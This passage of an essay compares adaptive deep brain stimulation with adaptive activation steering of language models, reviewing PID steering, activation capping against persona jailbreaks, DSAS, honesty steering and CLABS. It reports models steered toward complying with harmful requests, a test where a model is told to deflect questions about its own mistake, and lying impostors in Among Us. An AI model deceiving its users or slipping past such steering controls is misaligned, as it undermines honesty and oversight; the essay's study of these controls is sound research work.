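Among the three patients on medication, beta power has no correlation with symptoms. Patient C has nine times as much beta power as patient A but the same symptom score. Within each patient, however, a 10-unit rise in beta power always comes with a 20-point rise in the symptom score. An implant only has to track one person, so it can work well if the clinician sets the thresholds for that person. In the Berlin study, the final upper thresholds ranged from 225 to 3,160 in the device's units.

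The example shows that a weak correlation between patients is compatible with a strong signal within each one, but it does not show that beta power is such a signal. The Berlin study gives several reasons for caution. In 3 of 16 brain hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days, so thresholds that had worked stopped working. In 6 of 16, stimulation amplitude was stuck at one of its limits at the first follow-up. Patients needed an average of nearly eight programming visits. Six of the eight patients stayed on adaptive stimulation, and overall well-being improved significantly in three of the seven who completed programming, but the patients knew which kind of stimulation they were receiving.

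Low beta power is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the patient is doing well or that the implant has lost the signal. A patient named Benjamin describes the second case in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For several weeks, his implant often failed to detect a strong enough signal and dropped the amplitude to its minimum during the day. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech and had a few falls. He eventually went back to continuous stimulation. This is one person's account, but Busch and colleagues saw a similar failure in their clinic, where one patient's amplitude stayed at the lower limit while symptoms persisted.

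Interference can cause the opposite error. Movement and the electrical activity of the heart can contaminate the recording, and the implant may register them as beta activity. If a patient has involuntary movements because the dose is too high, those movements can raise the reading, which makes the implant increase the dose and worsen the movements. Involuntary movements occurred during adjustment in four of the eight patients studied by Busch and colleagues, who suspected this feedback. In one patient, a test confirmed that the rise in the signal during walking came mainly from interference. The researchers switched to a recording from the less affected side, lowered the upper amplitude limit and set the implant to wait 3.6 seconds before responding.

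Heartbeats and limb movements don't disturb readings of a steered language model's activations, but even a clean reading can be a poor measure of what matters. Beta power has the same weakness because it doesn't track tremor well, and its relationship with mood and thinking is limited and inconsistent. An implant could therefore keep beta power in the intended range while the patient became apathetic or reckless, because it doesn't measure those changes.

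### Looking for a signal of mood

To treat depression or OCD with closed-loop stimulation, researchers need a signal that represents the patient's mental state. Fleeting and colleagues describe several attempts, and in most of them researchers are still looking for that signal.

Valerie Voon's team studied 26 patients with treatment-resistant depression who received stimulation in the nucleus accumbens and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a nearby area. The strength of the slow theta rhythm in the bed nucleus, recorded soon after surgery, predicted how patients would respond over the following year. A control signal must follow changes in an individual patient's mood, which a predictor of response may not do. More usefully, later recordings were associated with depression symptoms and tracked brief states of anxiety, but an implant that used this signal might not be able to tell which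 of the two had changed.

In an ongoing OCD trial, surgeons temporarily implanted up to 15 recording electrodes in each of 12 patients to test many sites before choosing where to place the permanent leads. In the first four patients, stimulation brought immediate relief, but the most effective site differed between them. A machine-learning model could recognise periods of severe symptoms from the recordings. Each patient had a different pattern, though some features recurred. Clinicians may therefore have to find a new signal for each person with OCD, whereas with beta power they can use the same kind of signal in most patients and adjust only the thresholds.

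Voon's team has also tested a working closed-loop system that affects decisions. Nine people with Parkinson's disease played a card game that involved betting while the researchers recorded theta activity in the subthalamic nucleus. When theta activity rose about two standard deviations above its resting level, the system delivered one second of stimulation. The patients avoided risk more with stimulation than without it.

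This result shows that a closed loop can change a tendency that people might consider part of someone's character. The comparison was with no stimulation, so the result does not show that the feedback was necessary. In an earlier experiment, stimulation that was timed to the moment of decision and did not respond to a brain signal also reduced betting. A better control would give each patient the same number of pulses at times unrelated to theta activity.

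Adaptive stimulation is also harder to time for mood than for stiffness. Stiffness responds quickly, so an implant soon receives feedback on each change. Mood can take days or weeks to settle, so an implant that adjusts quickly could keep raising the dose before the first increase had taken full effect. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe adaptive stimulation for non-motor symptoms as still exploratory.

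### Personality and control of the device

Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, asked 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on adaptive trials, open questions about ethical problems. The researchers raised concerns about personality or identity in 30% of the interviews, about patients' autonomy and control in 57%, and about automatic adjustment, including the validity of the signal, in 65%. These percentages measure researchers' concerns and cannot be used to estimate how often adaptive stimulation changes patients' personalities.

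Several of the concerns were about what counts as a normal mood. The goal is easier to define for tremor, because patients want it to stop. One researcher imagined an implant that wrongly detects hypomania in a patient who is happy at a family wedding. It would lower the stimulation, and the patient's depression or OCD could return. Another researcher pointed out that patients may see tremor as a malfunction but regard mood, anxiety and energy as part of who they are.

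One interviewee warned that an adaptive system aimed at the wrong outcome could cause more side effects without anyone knowing. Normally, a clinician assesses the patient before changing the stimulation, but an adaptive implant changes it repeatedly while the patient is at home. Patients may not realise that a change in how they feel followed a change in stimulation.

The researchers disagreed about how much control patients should have. Some wanted patients to be able to reject a change, and one suggested that the implant could alert them before making it. Others worried that patients with electrodes in the brain's reward circuits might keep turning the stimulation up, as the woman with chronic pain did in the 1986 case. They were more willing to give control to people with tremor. Some also wanted limits on clinicians, because a doctor who can change a patient's mood remotely has considerable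 power over them.

In the four-patient trial, the men could stop the adaptive mode with a hand-held device. Benjamin had to go to his clinic for each small adjustment within the adaptive mode. He wants patients to have some control over the limits. This seems reasonable for movement symptoms, because people can usually tell when they are underdosed. Patient control is riskier for mood, because the stimulation may affect the judgment patients would use to set it.

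An adaptive implant has one advantage for investigating changes in personality. The device used in Berlin stores ten-minute averages of both the signal and the stimulation amplitude. If a spouse reports that a patient was unusually reckless one afternoon, clinicians can look up the amplitude at that time and test it again in the clinic.

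## Experiments with adaptive steering

A steering strength that corrects one answer may be unnecessary or harmful in the next, so several research groups have tried to adjust it automatically. Their methods differ in what they measure and when they adjust the steering. PID steering takes all its measurements before anyone uses the model, and another method takes them once per prompt. Activation capping and two similar methods take measurements at every token as the model writes. Another method also keeps a record of recent tokens, and a study of robots measures the movements that the steered model produces.

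### Measurements made in advance

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) adapts PID control, a standard method from industrial automation. A PID controller acts on the error, the gap between the desired and actual states. Its proportional term responds to the current error, its integral term to the sum of past errors, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing.

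Suppose a room should be at 20 degrees but loses 2 degrees an hour through its walls, and each hour a heater adds half of the gap between the current temperature and the target. With this proportional control alone, the room settles at 16 degrees, where the heater adds the 2 degrees that the room loses. The 4-degree gap remains because a smaller gap would produce too little heat to offset the loss. An integral term keeps increasing the heat for as long as the gap lasts, which closes it but can make the room too hot. A derivative term limits this overshoot by reducing the heat when the gap is shrinking quickly.

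Nguyen and colleagues argue that ordinary steering is a form of proportional control. In their account, the error r(k) at layer k is the usual difference in means, for example between non-toxic and toxic prompts. Ordinary steering pushes in proportion to this error. They prove that some error remains if the layers keep disturbing the state, just as the room stays too cold. Their own steering vector adds the two missing terms:

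u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

Each of the three constants sets the weight of one term. If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2 and Kₚ is 1, proportional steering pushes by 2 at the third layer. If Kᵢ and K_d are both 0.1, PID steering pushes by 2 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.6.

The researchers tested the method on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. A classifier and a judge model each measured how often the output was toxic. In the table, "proportional" is the closest earlier method, which also computes its vectors layer by layer.

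| Model and steering | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 4.2% | 13.4% | 14.0 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, proportional | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, PID | 0.5% | 2.9% | 15.2 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 5.8% | 15.0% | 9.1 | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, proportional | 1.2% | 5.1% | 9.8 | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, PID | 0.7% | 4.4% | 9.6 | 64.5% |

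Proportional steering accounted for most of the improvement. The two extra terms reduced toxicity a little further, by amounts similar to the variation between runs. In a second test, the researchers steered models to comply with harmful requests. PID vectors succeeded more often than difference-in-means vectors in all five models in the main comparison, by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points.

The feedback in this design, which the paper calls closed-loop, runs from layer to layer on training prompts. The researchers compute the steering vector for one layer, apply it to those prompts, let the next layer process the result, and measure the average error that remains. This produces a fixed set of vectors that stays the same whatever the model writes during use, so the method cannot respond if the model's persona changes ten turns into a conversation. In the clinical sense, the method is open-loop,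 and its closest counterpart in deep brain stimulation is a careful programming session followed by constant stimulation.

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, took inspiration from non-invasive methods of modulating brain signals. They trained a small network to read a model's activations at the last token of the prompt and choose a steering strength and a weight for each layer. The strength should be near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, using this method to steer towards refusal raised the refusal rate from 32% to 93% on a benchmark of toxic prompts, and from 12% to 79% on a set of jailbreaks. The method adapts to each request, but it has no feedback either, because nothing the model writes in its answer can change the strength.

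### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to keep a model near its default persona. At every token, it reads the model's position on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates default answers from role-play. Despite its name, it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, v·h is the reading, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 2 and the reading is 0.5, the minimum of −1.5 and 0 is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the reading to 2. If the reading is 3, the minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, so the state does not change.

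To choose τ, the researchers collected readings from 912,000 answers that the models gave as themselves or in other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these readings. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was close to the average reading for default answers. Many ordinary answers must therefore contain readings below τ, so capping probably alters them as well as answers in which the persona has drifted.

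Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%. This reduction is relative to a high starting rate, so roughly 26 to 35% of these attempts would still succeed.

Lu and colleagues used four tests to check whether capping reduced a model's abilities: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills". Performance held up on all four, and some settings improved it slightly. But they chose the settings using the same prompts and tests on which they reported results, so capping may do somewhat worse on new ones.

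The tests do not cover creative writing, political and moral judgment, flattery, or refusal of harmless requests. Capping seems most likely to do harm in creative writing. In the same study, requests for a particular authorial voice moved models away from the Assistant end of the axis, so a novelist who asks for a rougher, more ironic style could trigger capping and receive blander prose.

The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. Qwen still played the broker of inside information but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. With a user who was withdrawing from other people, it remained supportive but gently encouraged contact with others. The replays reused messages the user had written in reply to the uncapped model, so a real user might have responded differently to the capped answers. The researchers note that a study with human users would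 help.

### Steering some tokens more than others

Activation capping has a built-in target, the default persona. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, developed a more general method, DSAS, which can adjust almost any existing form of steering. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates how closely the current token's activation resembles unwanted text, such as toxic sentences. Its estimate g runs from 0 to 1 and scales the push. For ordinary addition, this gives

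h′ = h + gαv

If α is 8, a token with g = 0.05 receives a push of only 0.4, while one with g = 0.9 receives 7.2.

Training the classifiers requires a control set of neutral examples in addition to the usual two sets for computing the vector. The researchers used 32 sentences in each set. They compared ordinary steering with and without DSAS, choosing for each the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the output for difference-in-means vectors.

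| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

DSAS also reduced toxicity further with two other steering methods, in all three models. These are clear gains, but the limits on perplexity and MMLU protect only ordinary text. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, where g should be low and the push weak. Good scores show that DSAS mostly leaves harmless text alone, but they are little evidence of text quality where the push is strong, and DSAS allows a higher α than before.

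In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity, and made the steering twice as strong with DSAS as without it. Given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model wrote about programming under ordinary steering but continued the story with DSAS. Given a sentence about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with DSAS avoided bananas. With one steering method, it wrote about cheese instead and stayed fairly sensible, but with another it wrote that the monkey "lives in the file". These are single examples, but they suggest that researchers should measure coherence separately on the prompts that trigger steering.

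The method also depends on its classifiers. If a classifier cannot distinguish toxic from neutral activations, its estimates stay near 0.5, and the method steers every token by about the same amount. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard this as a safe fallback, since the result is ordinary steering. But a user would get the side effects of ordinary steering without any sign that the adjustment had failed.

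*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a boundary, rather than a continuous scale, to decide when to steer. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the activations of honest and dishonest answers. As the model writes, they steer only the tokens whose classifier score falls on the dishonest side. They tried two methods, one that moves the score to a fixed value in the range of honest answers and one that reflects it across the boundary.

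For example, suppose the boundary is 0 and the target is 4. The target method moves a token at −3 to 4, and the mirror method moves it to 3, so the pushes are similar (7 and 6). The target method also moves a token at −0.1 to 4, a push of 4.1, but the mirror method moves it only to 0.1, a push of 0.2. Neither method moves a token at 0.5.

The main test gave the model a role in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The system prompt told it to deflect questions about the mistake. In Llama 3.3 70B, uniform steering and the two selective methods made the answers considerably more honest. Honesty scores were about 62 to 77 out of 100, and coherence was 87 to 89.

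The methods differed much more in their side effects than in their benefits. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, a judge compared steered answers with those of the unsteered model, so 50% would mean no loss of quality. Under honesty steering, Llama won about 42% of comparisons with the mirror method but only about 9% with either the target method or uniform steering. Many tokens in ordinary answers had readings near or below the honesty boundary, and the target method needlessly moved them a long way. The target method caused no such loss in Qwen3.6-27B, or in Llama under compassion steering.

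The researchers also ran five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about compassion, whereas few steering studies test multiple turns. All three methods maintained the intended trait. Uniform steering caused the most repetition, within and between turns, while the mirror method stayed closest to the unsteered baseline. With uniform steering for compassion, coherence also declined over the ten turns, which a single-turn test would have missed.

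Honesty steering also worked outside the situations used to develop it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. In the social deduction game Among Us, the researchers steered only the two impostors, who have to lie to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. The mirror method had smaller gains in both tests because it steers more gently.

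### Keeping a record of recent tokens

DSAS and the honesty methods treat each token on its own, so they cannot distinguish a brief dip from a steady decline. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) adds a running record across tokens. It fixes the steering strength and limits steering to a set share of tokens, called the budget, so the method only has to choose which tokens to steer.

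Their simpler method steers the tokens whose readings are furthest from the target behaviour. The one with a record, called CLABS, computes each token's error e, the gap between the desired reading and the actual one, and updates an average that gives recent errors more weight:

ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe

It then steers the token with probability

p = p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē

kept between 0 and 1. The constants κₚ and κᵢ weight the current error and the running average, so this is proportional and integral control applied to the text as the model writes it. Suppose p₀ is 0.3, κₚ is 0.1, κᵢ is 0.2 and β is 0.5, and the average starts at zero. A single error of 2 raises the average to 1 and the probability to 0.7. If the error stays at 2 for three tokens, the average reaches 1.75 and the probability rises to 0.85.

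The researchers tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using them to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness. With the smallest budgets, both methods had two to three times as much effect as steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens. For fear and sadness, CLABS steered about half of the tokens and achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

They also steered Gemma against toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions. A judge model compared its answers with unsteered ones.

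| Tokens steered | Perplexity of the answers | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, furthest from the target | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

The choice of tokens clearly matters, since steering a random half of them damaged fluency much more. The running record mattered much less. CLABS had slightly lower perplexity than the simpler method but won slightly fewer comparisons. Its advantage in producing the target effect appeared mainly when the budget was small.

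Unlike PID steering, CLABS has feedback while the model is in use. Each steered token affects the following ones, and their readings affect whether CLABS steers again. This loop could swing back and forth, so Eshraghi and colleagues worked out which settings keep it stable. Their proof assumes that the reading responds linearly to steering, so it does not guarantee stability in a real model. They also show that the running average reduces the lasting error without eliminating it, because older errors gradually fade from the average.

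### Feedback from a robot's movements

All these controllers measure the model's activations, which may not reflect its behaviour. In robots, researchers can measure behaviour directly. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. They tried to make a simulated arm move higher or faster during household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave.

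The researchers steered ten neurons associated with words for movement, such as "up" and "forward". Fixed steering held these neurons at a constant value of 5, 10 or 20. A PID controller instead measured the arm's height or speed at each step and set the value between 0 and 20 according to the error. The researchers also trained a separate controller for each task by trial and error, rewarding it for completing the task as well as for height or speed. Once trained, this controller used the neurons' activations instead of measuring the movement directly.

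Without steering, the arm completed 71.4% of tasks. Strong fixed steering cut this to 27.4% when steering for height and 1.8% when steering for speed. In one case, the arm lifted the mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave. With the PID controller, the arm completed 71% of tasks for height and 72.5% for speed. With the trained controller, it completed 73.9% and 76.1%.

These figures look like weaker support for feedback when considered alongside the target effect. The table averages the results for speed over the four groups of tasks.

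| Steering for speed | Average speed, cm per second | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 12.3 | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Trained controller | 14.2 | 76.1% |

The feedback controllers preserved task success but hardly changed the arm's speed, although the PID controller's target was 30 centimetres per second. Average height hardly changed either. Weak fixed steering did about as well as the PID controller on both measures. Strong fixed steering lowered average speed but made the fast parts of the movement faster, an effect the controllers lacked. The simplest explanation is that the controllers avoided harm mostly by steering very little. The trained controller's higher success rate may come from its training, which rewarded it for completing tasks.

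A second set of tasks, from BridgeData V2, gives better evidence. The trained controller raised the arm's average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and the share of completed tasks from 40% to 48.9%. Strong fixed steering reached 25.2 centimetres per second but completed only 14.9% of tasks. The comparison did not include a weaker fixed setting that matched the controller's speed, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from feedback. ADAPT-PD, the main trial of adaptive implants, did not answer this question either.

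### Side effects that the controller does not measure

A steering controller, like an implant that tracks only beta power, cannot respond to changes it does not measure, so it matters what else the researchers tested.

| Method | What it responds to in use | Effects measured besides the target |
|---|---|---|
| PID steering | Nothing | Perplexity, MMLU and six small benchmarks |
| Hegazy and colleagues' controller | The prompt | Language and reasoning tasks |
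| Activation capping | Each token | Instructions, knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence |
| DSAS | Each token | Perplexity and general benchmarks |
| Honesty steering | Each token | Coherence, repetition, knowledge, quality of ordinary answers |
| CLABS | Each token and recent ones | Fluency, repetition, variety, quality of ordinary answers |
| Robot control | Movement or neuron activations | Task success |

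The experiments with activation capping, DSAS, honesty steering, CLABS and the robot arm measured some off-target effects while the controller was responding to the model. The language-model experiments mostly measured ability and fluency, where Siu and colleagues' results suggest side effects are least likely to appear. None of the experiments surveyed off-target effects as broadly as Ong and colleagues did in their cross-effect matrix for ordinary steering.

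Steering fewer tokens should reduce side effects in answers where the steering stays off. There is less reason to expect improvement where it switches on, especially if researchers also raise the strength. A useful experiment would compare fixed and adaptive steering at strengths that produce the same target effect, measure the full list of behaviours under both, and report results separately for answers with little steering and answers with a lot. If the target effects are not matched, a controller could appear safe only because it does almost nothing, as the robot results illustrate.

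Another problem with activation capping is that it directly sets the activation it measures. After capping, the reading at that layer is at least τ regardless of what the model goes on to write, so it is not evidence that the persona has returned to normal. Developers would need a separate measurement, such as a judge model's rating of the text. Adaptive implants do not have this problem because they change the current and then measure how the brain's rhythm responds, so the new reading contains some information about the effect.

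DSAS has a milder form of this problem, because each layer's classifier reads activations already steered at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that later layers therefore steer less when the activation already looks harmless, which helps prevent overcorrection. But the classifier's output does not show whether the text itself has become harmless or only the activation.

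### Signals that do not match the behaviour

A controller can also respond to a signal that poorly tracks the problem it is meant to correct. Beta power is a poor guide to tremor and mood, and a model's position on the Assistant Axis is only moderately correlated with harmful answers. Capping would push a model playing an angel back about as far as one playing a demon, although the demon is more harmful. It also would not correct a harmful answer written in the style of a helpful assistant.

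The opposite error is a false alarm, as when an implant classifies a patient's happiness as hypomania. Requests for fiction could cause false alarms in capping. The honesty boundary produced measured false alarms in Llama, where the target method treated ordinary text as dishonest.

Researchers can check for both errors more easily than clinicians can. They could collect answers that human raters have judged acceptable or unacceptable, and count how often the controller acts on each kind. The answers should include difficult cases, such as a villain's speech in a story or harmful advice in a polite tone, because a controller that can only tell apart the obvious cases may fail on these.

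### Reviewing the thresholds

Adaptive implants needed repeated adjustment, partly because beta power drifted in some patients. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so its thresholds should not need adjustment for that reason. They can still become wrong when developers update the model or people use it differently.

The same rule for setting the honesty target worked for Qwen but damaged ordinary answers in Llama, and activation capping needed different layers in each model. Language may matter too. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's assistant direction differs between languages, so a minimum reading calibrated in English could be unsuitable in other languages.

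Some evidence also suggests that a steering direction can remain effective after a model is updated. Llama 3.3 70B scored 46.2% for honesty on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made it broadly misaligned. Steering with the direction computed from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. A larger update could still shift the direction.

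Eshraghi and colleagues set each method's budget on one group of prompts, then measured the share of tokens it steered on new prompts. The share stayed close to the budget. Developers could adopt this simple check, and a sudden change in the share would be a reason to recalibrate. A controller that steers almost every token or almost none probably has the same fault as the adaptive implants whose amplitude was stuck at a limit.

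Logging the steering applied to each answer would also help investigate complaints. If a user reports that a model became strangely cheerful or evasive, developers could check how strongly the controller was steering at that point and rerun the conversation without steering.
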